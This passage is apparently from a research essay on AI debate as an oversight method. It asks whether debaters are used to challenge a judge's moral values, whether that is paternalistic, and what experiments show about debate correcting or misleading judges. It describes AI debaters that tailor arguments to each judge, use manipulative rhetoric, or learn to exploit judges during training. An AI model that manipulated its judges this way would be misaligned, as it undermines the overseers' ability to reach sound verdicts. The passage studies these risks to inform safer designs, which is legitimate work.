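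The calculation fails if the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a man who could save ten lives by telling a lie and who has a tiny credence that lying is infinitely wrong. He presumably also has some credence that letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, so neither option has a defined expected value. They reply that tiny chances of enormous outcomes cause the same problem when people are uncertain about facts, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution to that problem either.

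Philosophers disagree about how much of this to accept. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that any way of stopping tiny probabilities from dominating has worse consequences than letting them dominate, such as making a choice depend on unrelated events in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these problems affect only the less plausible ways of stopping this, and that the rest also apply to Wilkinson's view.

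Debate makes the problem more pressing because it gives the debaters a reason to look for extreme views. B's debater would only have to get the official to admit a 1% chance that the weight of 100 is right, which a modest person might readily do. A's debater could respond with an equally extreme view about duties to residents, and the winner might be whoever thought of the larger number. Designers could prevent this by limiting w to between 0 and 1, but they would then be deciding in advance which views can be considered. A moral parliament would give the extreme view one delegate in a hundred, however much is at stake according to that view. Newberry and Ord think this protection almost necessarily leads to inconsistency across decisions.

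### Uncertainty about the rules

An official who doubts their values may also doubt the rule for dealing with that doubt, and then the rule for choosing between rules. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level. People also soon reach levels they can't understand. MacAskill and colleagues suggest going up only until the official reaches a question they are no longer uncertain about, and acting on the answer. They also point out that every approach has to apply some rule to people who doubt it, since somebody might reject even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit."

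This stops the regress but doesn't choose a rule for the official, who still has to decide between the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 when p = 0.4. When p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, the official doesn't have to choose, because every rule in the table gives the same answer. So uncertainty about the rules matters in the same cases that the protocol would refer for more deliberation.

### Persuading the judge to doubt

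A skilled debater could shift p just as it could shift w. If the official maximises expected choiceworthiness and holds the value of a local life fixed, their credences have the same effect as a single weight w = 0.5 + 0.5p. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore has the same effect as raising w from 0.65 to 0.7, which changes the verdict from A to B.

The official may also find this kind of change easier to accept. Under an open-values rule, B's debater has to persuade an official whose weight is 0.5 that the right weight is above 2/3. Here it only has to persuade them that the right weight has more than a 1/3 chance of being 1. Someone who would never abandon 0.5 might grant that much after a few minutes, whether the argument was good or merely hard to answer. Under the likeliest-view rule, the debater would have to persuade them that this chance is above 1/2.

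Designers could fix the official's credences before the debate and forbid arguments about them. This would avoid training debaters to shift people's values, but it would bring back the main objection to the fixed-values rule, since debaters could not correct a mistaken p, just as they could not correct a mistaken w. Allowing the arguments would bring back the objections to open values. Stating credences shows the official's doubts but does not settle who should be allowed to change them.

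The conditional part of the verdict is harder for a debater to influence. B is the better programme above w = 2/3 whatever the official believes about w, and a debater can change that threshold only by changing the official's view of how many people each programme would save. Developers could reward debaters solely for getting the threshold right, and have the official apply their own credences after the debate. That would work for training a model to report how answers depend on values, but it wouldn't help the official decide whether p should be 0.3 or 0.4, which may be the only thing left to decide in the funding case.

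## Whether arguing someone out of a value is paternalistic

Two people can agree that the official's weight of 0.5 is too low and still disagree about whether to let B's debater argue against it. One may think that arguing with officials treats them as able to respond to reasons, while the other may think it implies they can't be trusted to work out their own values.

Philosophers usually regard giving reasons as respectful. Cholbi (2016) cites remarks in which John Stuart Mill rules out compelling or controlling people but permits reasoning with them, persuading them and entreating them. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, note that writers often contrast rational persuasion with manipulation and coercion because they think someone who has only heard reasons can still make up their own mind.

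### Tsai's three conditions

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, quotes Tsai's main example. Peter's daughter Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, and she has another month to decide. Peter worries that she will overlook something and choose philosophy, which he considers a serious mistake. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and other information about the two professions. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his own mind.

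Peter's attempt to persuade Claire meets Tsai's three conditions for paternalism. He acts because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good. He conveys this distrust, partly by coming to her so soon. He also intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently. On Tsai's account, Claire loses something even if law is the better career, because a decision like this should be her own as well as correct.

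An open-values debate could meet the same conditions. Designers might permit value arguments because they distrust officials' moral judgement, and the official might realise this. B's debater might then present a polished case against a weight of 0.5 before the official had thought about it at all. The distrust would have to come from the designers, since a debater trained to win will argue regardless of how good the official's judgement is.

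The official already writes down a weight before an open-values debate, and giving them time to think about it first would make the debate less intrusive. Mitchell and Douglas imagine an acquaintance offering unsolicited arguments about whether to have an abortion to a woman who has just discovered that she is pregnant. They think the acquaintance should at least wait until she has had time to think, and that arguing after she has firmly decided is even more disrespectful. By the same reasoning, value arguments should come after the official has settled on a provisional weight but before the official commits the money.

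A rule that covers every judge also conveys less distrust than one aimed at particular people. If designers allowed value arguments only for officials with weights below 2/3, those officials would know somebody had judged them deficient. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2024) argues that the distance between state and citizen makes state paternalism less objectionable than paternalism between individuals. A general rule gives a company that runs debates some of the same distance from its judges.

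### Three replies to Tsai

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable, but he thinks the wrong lies in acting against a person's will, not in making their life less valuable. On this view, Claire would have little to complain about if she had asked her father for everything he could find against a career in philosophy, even if he privately expected her to choose badly. But an official who had told the debaters not to challenge their values could object even to an excellent argument against 0.5.

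Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that any paternalism in rational persuasion must be epistemic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of what they come to believe or understand. He also thinks Peter falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, so the example doesn't count against persuasion that meets it. Bondy's classification fits the funding case only if the official can be right or wrong about w. Someone who thinks w merely expresses what the official cares about can't say that raising it improves the official's knowledge. The fixed-values rule may also be paternalistic in Bondy's sense, because a moderator who deletes a value argument to stop it misleading the official is interfering with an inquiry too.

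Galley replies that each of Tsai's conditions is a matter of degree. Nobody would try to persuade a person whose reasoning they trusted completely, so every attempt involves some distrust. Peter would have done much less wrong if he had thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article, and had mentioned it tentatively. Galley mainly objects that Peter expects Claire to consider his reasons but won't consider hers. Galley says respect between reasoners requires each to be "open to learning from" the other, a phrase from the philosopher Colin Marshall.

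AI debaters fail this test by design. In a 2026 experiment with human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues told debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had debaters answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their own side. So an official who offers B's debater a reason for 0.5 will get a rebuttal, however good the reason is. But a debater refuses because of its role, as a barrister does, whereas Peter's refusal to listen suggests that he doesn't see Claire as an equal. The official's reasons also still matter, because the official gives the verdict. The lack of reciprocity is more serious if nobody has explained the debater's role, since the official may then mistake the debater for an adviser.

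### When withholding an argument is paternalistic

Galley also argues that saying nothing can be paternalistic. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David decides she can't respond to the evidence he is about to present, so he doesn't mention it to her. Galley thinks this is paternalistic because David substitutes his own low estimate of her competence for her judgement.

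The argument builds on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that it is paternalistic to take over something that is properly under another person's control. On her view, people can do this by failing to act, and without any concern for the other person's welfare. Galley counts forming one's own moral judgements as something properly under a person's control.

By this standard, designers are being paternalistic, like David, if they impose a fixed-values rule because they think officials can't cope with value arguments, but not if they impose it because a company has no authority over a public budget or because they distrust their own debaters. Galley thinks it isn't paternalistic for a man to avoid arguing about climate change if he does so because he doubts he can present clear and reliable information. Designers may similarly fear that their debaters would mislead anybody, however competent.

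Galley has doubts about compromises like requiring debaters to argue only from commitments the official already holds. He calls persuading people by appealing to what already concerns them "pandering", and he thinks it presupposes some distrust of their judgement. For instance, B's debater might have a direct argument that deaths matter equally everywhere, but withhold it because the official responds more readily to talk of the region's reputation for generosity. Galley considers pandering less distrustful than giving up on persuasion altogether, so an official would have more reason to resent a complete ban on value arguments than this requirement.

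### Choosing which true reasons to give

A persuader can also wrong someone without saying anything false. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is strongly pro-choice and is discussing abortion with Bob. Anna leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, because she thinks he would be mistaken to do so.

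Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim, she sincerely believes the claim is justified, and she knows of something true that he might count against it. She withholds it for that reason, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to. Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob because he hasn't agreed to be treated this way and because she takes over a judgement that was his to make. Her strategy also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it works only while Bob doesn't know about it.

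Debate offers some protection. Breakey excludes cases where the listener knows that the speaker is an advocate, and an official who understands how debaters earn their rewards should expect each of them to leave things out. Each debater also gains by pointing out what the other omits, so if B's debater doesn't mention that local residents paid for the health service, A's debater will.

But a debater gains nothing by making an argument that helps neither side. The most important moral point may be that the official should put the question to a council drawn from both regions instead of deciding alone. This supports neither Programme A nor Programme B, so the official may never hear it.

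Debaters can also choose different reasons for different judges. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a politician who uses only honest, well-supported arguments but shows each voter online just the ones most likely to persuade that voter. The voters assume they have seen his whole case, so they form a false picture of what he stands for. Mitchell compares this to correctly telling a driver that the station is at the end of the next road, without mentioning that the road is one-way and cars can't reach the station from there.

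A debater that argued before a hundred officials could appeal to religious duty with one and to cross-border trade with another. Each official would hear an opponent's reply, but wouldn't know that the debater had picked the argument for its effect on people like them. Telling the debaters nothing about the official except the weight would make it harder to tailor arguments this way, and publishing all the transcripts together could expose the tailoring.

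An opponent can supply a missing fact more easily than it can undo the effect of a persuasive style. Liu and colleagues told both sides in debates about detective stories to stick to the facts of the stories, and manipulative rhetoric still shifted people's verdicts. However, they added the rhetoric to one side's speeches without changing the other side's, so the opponent had no chance to point it out.

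An official facing a much stronger debater may also give in without understanding why. Galley borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sarah McGrath between transparent evidence, which shows why a claim is true, and opaque evidence, which only indicates that it is. A student who finds "prove this theorem" on an examination paper can infer that the theorem is true but can't say why. An official might raise w to 0.7 because they followed the argument about last winter's helicopter rescue and accepted it, or because they thought such a clever system was probably right. In the second case they have deferred to the debater. Galley thinks that deferring on beliefs that shape who a person is can fall short of the important ideal of being the author of one's own identity. Designers could check for this by asking the official to restate the argument in their own words and give the best reply to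 it.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, tends to undermine people's ownership of their views, while Socratic philosophical inquiry can change views without doing so. A debater with an assigned side is practising rhetoric in this sense. But an official who questions both debaters and is free to reject what either says may be doing something closer to philosophy.

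### The judge's own life and other people's lives

Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that gives ten more years in pain and one that gives seven without pain. The patient counts a year in pain as 0.6 of a painless year, so the ten years are worth six painless years and the second treatment is better. A debater who persuaded the patient to raise this figure to 0.8 would reverse the verdict, because the ten years would then be worth eight. If the designers allowed this because they thought patients undervalue life with pain, they would be interfering for the patient's own good. Tsai's objection applies directly to this case unless the patient wanted to hear the argument.

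In the funding case, the people who stand to gain or lose live in the two regions, and the official only chooses between the regions. B's debater argues that the official should save 150 people instead of 100, not that the official would lead a better life with w = 1. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* requires the interference to be for the person's own good, so correcting the official to protect others isn't paternalism in the ordinary sense.

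Breakey makes a related point about jurors and about scientists who test the safety of medicines. People generally value thinking things through for themselves, but someone whose decision determines another person's guilt or safety has good reason to care most about getting it right, and would accept constraints that helped them do so. An official responsible for other people's health has a similar reason to accept being challenged.

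Shiffrin's wider account complicates this, since it doesn't require paternalism to involve concern for the person's welfare. In one of her examples, a man is asking a question at a talk when a colleague interrupts and takes over because she can put it better. If moral judgements are also a person's own to form, as Galley holds, then overriding the official's judgement could be paternalistic even with other people's lives at stake. But the official doesn't have the same claim to control whether people in the next region live as the man has to control his question, and B's debater leaves the official free to answer.

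A new value may also affect more than the decision that prompted it. An official who becomes convinced that distance has no moral importance might give away money they had saved for their children. Designers could limit this by having the debaters argue only about how much weight a public official should give distance in this budget, leaving aside what the official owes strangers in private life.

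Protecting outsiders doesn't justify every method. Breakey allows that manipulation might be acceptable in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but holds that good consequences don't ordinarily justify it. B's debater could manipulate the official without being paternalistic.

### Consent to having one's values challenged

Judges have usually asked for a debate but may not have asked for arguments about their values. An official who wants to know which programme saves more people hasn't agreed to discuss whether they care enough about outsiders, and neither has someone hired to judge training debates.

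Even a polite argument against someone's values may need their consent. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that people often keep political beliefs for personal reasons, such as their place in a community, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose the official's neighbours would shun anyone who sent money across the border. If B's debater ignores this, it is insensitive to what the official could lose by changing their mind. If it tells the official that fear of the neighbours explains the 0.5, it insults the official's reasoning. If it quietly makes the change feel safe, perhaps by mentioning respected local people who favour equal treatment, it manipulates the official.

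Marshall describes himself as "pro-persuasion" and doesn't conclude that people should stop persuading one another. He thinks rational consent, given with full understanding, can remove the disrespect. Good consequences can only outweigh it, and the persuader may still owe an apology.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides an example of persuasion without this kind of consent. A chatbot received a user's rating, from 1 to 9, of an immoral event. Its instructions were to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, and to choose a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5, without stating the direction. It was also instructed to respect the user and aim for a "more justified and more reflective" rating. But the direction depended only on the user's starting rating, and users who didn't know the direction couldn't agree to it. *The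 Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that a process that bypasses reasoning or consent raises ethical problems even when its goal is desirable.

It is therefore objectionably paternalistic for debaters to challenge the patient's values uninvited for the patient's own good. Openly challenging the official's values isn't, because a public official has a duty to hear from the people affected. Hidden persuasion would wrong either of them.

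Designers also can't infer consent from satisfaction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might form distorted beliefs, hand over value judgements or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer, but a thumbs-up doesn't show that they understood what they were giving up.

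Designers could instead ask for consent to each challenge. For example, a moderator would tell the official that B's debater wants to compare the weight of 0.5 with the helicopter rescue, and ask whether the official wants to hear the argument. For the patient, this answers most of the objection. The argument is no longer against the patient's will, which Davis's account requires for paternalism, and the patient can postpone it until they have thought alone. Patients may refuse the arguments they most need to hear, but they are entitled to when only their own lives are at stake. When the official refuses, people in the next region bear the consequences, so an official who won't listen to any challenge to 0.5 should perhaps pass the decision to someone who will.

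Advance consent would avoid these interruptions. The judge would agree before the debate that either side may challenge any of their values, and so couldn't later refuse only the uncomfortable arguments. But Marshall's standard requires judges to understand the possible outcomes, and few people can predict what a debater trained on thousands of debates will do to their values, especially since they may not notice it happening. Designers could tell judges how far earlier judges' weights moved, and let them stop at any time. A patient who agreed to judge on those terms would have little reason to call the debate paternalistic, but one who agreed without this information, or who couldn't stop, could still object.

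Marshall suggests that a person who fully understood the risks might even consent to underhand rhetorical tricks. The patient could perhaps do so, but the official can't consent on behalf of the two regions. The people there depend on the official's judgement and haven't agreed to let a debater trick the official about whose deaths matter.

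## Whether debate corrects mistaken judges when the answer is known

People who let their values be challenged presumably hope to end up with better ones. That hope is reasonable only if debate moves mistaken judges towards the right answer more often than it moves correct judges away from it. Researchers can count both when a question has a known answer, and several groups have done so with people who held false beliefs.

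### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposing views

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o were the debaters.

Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Both groups gained about 7 points, with mainstream judges rising from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. In another 448 sessions that used consultancy, where the AI argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

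The abstract's figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics compare debate with consultancy, so they differ from these gains. Mainstream judges were 71.1% accurate after debate and 55.9% accurate after consultancy. Consultancy had lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points, which accounts for about half of the 15.2-point gap. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

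The two groups were also almost equally accurate before the debates, perhaps because a sceptical outlook did not favour the wrong answer on many of the claims. For example, someone who trusts masks can still wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistakes about particular claims, which both groups made, than that it corrects a mistaken outlook.

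Confident judges were harder to correct. Judges whose starting confidence was below 40% abandoned a wrong answer 61.5% of the time, but those who started at 70% or above did so only 33.3% of the time. An official who has used a weight of 0.5 for years probably resembles the more confident group.

### Judges with a false general belief

In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked each judge before the debate what they generally believed about a technology, and roughly half held a false belief. The researchers chose ten technologies that most people know little about and wrote claims that would seem plausible to someone with the false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when it actually banned them. Two copies of Claude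 Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each claim in three turns of up to 100 words.

Among 92 people who answered a claim and then judged a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve among the 80 consultancy judges (51.3% to 48.8%), although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Because the debate judges started below 50%, tossing a coin would also have improved their accuracy. But they don't seem to have been guessing. They changed 23 answers, and 19 of the changes were from wrong to right. If they had changed answers at random, only 13 or 14 would have gone from wrong to right.

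Accuracy among the 45 judges who held the false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Their gain on its own was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the second figure wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after the same allowance). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because these judges were almost as accurate as those who answered about the claim they had seen debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for these judges, so the benefit might transfer fully or hardly at all. Transfer matters a great deal for values,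 because without it an official might accept that sending the helicopter across the border was right and still apply a weight of 0.5 to every other decision.

### When debate starts to do harm

A group's gain from debate depends on how often its members were right to begin with, because only people who are wrong can be corrected and only people who are right can be misled. Let a be the group's initial accuracy. Let h be the harmful change rate, the share of right answers that become wrong, and let b be the helpful change rate, the share of wrong answers that become right. Debate then spoils a fraction ah of all the answers and corrects a fraction (1 − a)b. It raises accuracy only if

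(1 − a)b > ah, or equivalently a < b/(b + h).

Among the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates, 8.6% of all answers went from right to wrong and 15.5% went from wrong to right. Dividing the first figure by the 64.2% who started right gives h ≈ 0.134, and dividing the second by the 35.8% who started wrong gives b ≈ 0.433. The break-even accuracy is 0.433/0.567, or about 76%. If these rates held, debate would make a group that started above this threshold less accurate. The researchers do not report the threshold, which is calculated here from their published figures. The table applies it to both experiments.

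| Judges and protocol | Right at the start | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers corrected (b) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, debate | 64% | 13% | 43% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, consultancy | 63% | 36% | 42% | 54% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges, debate | 62% | 17% | 46% | 73% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges, consultancy | 59% | 25% | 49% | 66% |
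| Technology claims, debate | 41% | 11% | 35% | 77% |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 51% | 44% | 41% | 48% |

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, or slightly less often. Its advantage came from turning far fewer right answers into wrong ones. A debater who argues for the wrong answer faces an opponent who points out the flaws, while a consultant does not. If the same held for values, letting A's debater reply would do more to keep an official from abandoning a good weight than to correct an official who had a bad one.

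The thresholds are rough. The 76% is based on 20 harmful changes and 36 helpful ones, and its 95% interval runs from about 67% to 84% even if every session is treated as independent. For the technology debates, which had only four harmful changes, the threshold's interval runs from about 55% to 90%.

The rates may also not be fixed, because judges who know more are probably harder to mislead. When Carro and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge, it started at 84.8%, well above either threshold, and debate still raised it to 90.4%. The 76% figure is therefore not a general limit on debate, but it is a reason to measure h before giving debates to judges who already do well.

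Accuracy would level off at the same threshold if debates were repeated. If the mainstream judges debated the same claims again and kept changing their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would rise from 64.2% to 71.1%, then to 74.1%, and would approach 76% without passing it, however many rounds were added.

### Voting, discussion and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, as Voudouris and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds. They grouped people who had read the same debate into threes afterwards and counted their votes. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the experiment.

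Discussion added nothing. People who talked a debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Weighting by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were right more often. After a debate, 61.3% of people's answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A jury choosing w could also weight its votes by confidence, but nobody has shown that people who are sure of their moral priorities have better ones.

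Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Among these, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize strong arguments.

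Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Since two similar methods gave such different results, designers can't yet rely on a model playing a biased official to predict how that official would respond to a debate.

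When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy in these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference by itself. The results support the theoretical case for diverse juries, but Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they can't tell which kind of diversity helped.

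### Rhetoric and confirmation bias

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and had not been trained to persuade this kind of judge. Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment gives some idea of what manipulative debaters could do. It tested four tactics: longer speeches, jargon, logical fallacies, and leaning heavily on the first thing the judge had heard.

The overall shift towards whichever side used such rhetoric was 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish that any single device worked. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so an average attempt at manipulation might have less effect.

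Applying this shift to the COVID-19 debates gives a rough idea of its possible effect. Suppose only the side defending the wrong answer used such rhetoric, and that it moved the mainstream judges by the same 8.6 points whatever they first believed. Then h would rise from 0.134 to 0.22, b would fall from 0.433 to 0.347, and the break-even accuracy would drop from 76% to about 61%. Because the judges started above that, at 64.2%, debate would slightly lower their accuracy, to about 62.5%. Detective stories and medical claims may differ too much for the exact figures to hold, but an effect this size could cancel the whole benefit of debate.

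Trained debaters might do more damage. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters trained in this way will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In their training runs, capping each speech at 150 words prevented this. The cap also gave the critic less room to explain a subtle error, which could lower b as well as h.

More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues found that among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This may be because careful people are more likely to look at physical evidence, but designers could test whether directing judges towards it helps. However, an official deciding how much outsiders' lives matter has no comparable evidence to look for.

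Judges can also go wrong before a debate begins, if they know which answer the AI system favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with a simpler method than a full debate, asking 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same effect. They seem to have taken any fact that supported part of the answer as a reason to believe all of it.

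An earlier experiment in the same paper came closer to debate. In it, 192 people questioned a model that was right about three-quarters of the time, and half of them first saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from showing people both sides. Those who had seen both did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. This result fits the pattern in the table, since hearing an opposing case makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern simple protocols and provide little evidence about whether more elaborate ones will work.

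The obvious precaution is to hide the system's preferred answer from the judge. That will be hard if, for example, everyone in the official's department already knows the ministry's AI model recommends Programme A.

### Why the results may not carry over to values

People can learn to discount bad advice if they find out when it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning problems with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. These were one-sided conversations, and an opposing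 debater might have exposed the unreliable assistant. But an official deciding on w is like the students who got no feedback, because nobody will reveal the correct weight.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate that shows where the difference between facts and values lies. In the model, a world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters answer a question about the value of some function f of those features. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, and lying doesn't help because the judge could check. The judge starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different ways the world might be, and updates it as the debaters reveal features. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate of f wins.

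If f depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge then knows the value of f, so the honest debater can't lose. If f depends on just N + 1 features, the judge's estimate can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one with the wrong prior. They don't analyse this case, but their result seems to extend to it as long as the judge hasn't ruled out the truth. The prior affects only what the judge believes about facts that haven't been revealed, so the bias stops mattering once the debate has revealed all the relevant facts. Suppose a claim is true only if ten independent conditions all hold, and they do. An unbiased judge gives each condition a 50% chance, while a biased judge gives each a 10% chance. After an honest debater has established nine of them, the unbiased judge thinks the claim is 50% likely and the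 biased judge thinks it is 10% likely. Once the debater establishes the tenth, both are certain.

Debate could correct the official who used a weight of 0.8 but lowered the neighbouring hospitals' figures without evidence. If hospital records established the figure of 150, the verdict would change from A to B.

But the judge in the model always applies the right f, the standard for weighing the facts, and a mistaken value is a mistake in f. In the funding case, f multiplies the lives programme B saves by w, then compares the result with the lives A saves. If the right weight is 1, an official who uses 0.5 will choose A. No further fact about the two programmes will reveal the error, and a longer debate would only make the official more certain of the wrong answer.

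In the model, the judge can check any feature of the world by experiment, but no experiment measures w, so the right weight doesn't fit the model as another feature that B's debater could reveal. Treating it as one works better under the most modest standard of error, consistency with the judge's other commitments, because the official can check whether 0.5 conflicts with last winter's helicopter rescue.

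Researchers also cannot calculate h and b without an answer key. Suppose 100 officials judge the funding debate under an open-values rule. Before the debate, 60 favour A and 40 favour B. Afterwards, 20 of the 60 have moved to B and 4 of the 40 have moved to A. If B is the right choice, debate has raised accuracy from 40% to 56%, with b = 0.33 and h = 0.10. If A is right, the same verdicts mean that debate has lowered accuracy from 60% to 44%, with b = 0.10 and h = 0.33.

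Carro and colleagues left contested moral and political questions out of their experiment because these have no objective answer, so a debate that shifted people's beliefs about them wouldn't show that anyone's judgement had improved. They note that people tend to hold their strongest beliefs on such subjects. Their 2025 experiment with moral dilemmas avoided this problem by measuring how persuasive the debaters were instead of how accurate the judge was. They plan a separate study of subjective questions that would use other measures, such as bias and fairness.

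## Whether a changed value is an improved one

Without an answer key, researchers can't count how often a moral debate corrects its judges, but they can measure whether a conversation changes someone's moral views, in which direction, and for how long. Two groups did this in 2026 with chatbots that argued for one side.

### Chatbots that moved moral views both ways

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other from outcomes. The researchers gave 124 people the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. At first, everyone answered alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot before answering. Two weeks after that, everyone answered alone again.

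In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce better results overall, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, a similar act would produce worse results, so rules and outcomes both count against it. Researchers can therefore score the two inclinations separately. The standard formula defines a person's outcome score, U, as the share of harmful acts they reject when rules and outcomes agree, minus the share they reject when the two conflict. Their rule score is the share they reject in the conflict cases, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when rules and outcomes agree, and six out of ten when they conflict, has an outcome score of 0.3 and a rule score of about 0.86.

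Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group, and people who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Since everyone answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, some people may have remembered their earlier answers, although the researchers think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

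In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them alone. Everyone then rated 11 policies that their local government might adopt, including mandatory vaccination, firearm restrictions, legal euthanasia and the death penalty. The chatbots hadn't discussed any of the 11. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and the researchers estimate that this increase lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores, but this increase had no detectable effect on views about any policy.

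The researchers had predicted this pattern. People who focus on avoiding wrongdoing tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, and supporting a new policy can feel like an action. People who focus on outcomes may still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. The estimates cover only the effect that passed through the rule scores, so they don't by themselves show that total support for each policy fell. But they suggest that an official who changes their values in a debate about clinics might also vote differently on vaccination, even though the debate didn't cover it.

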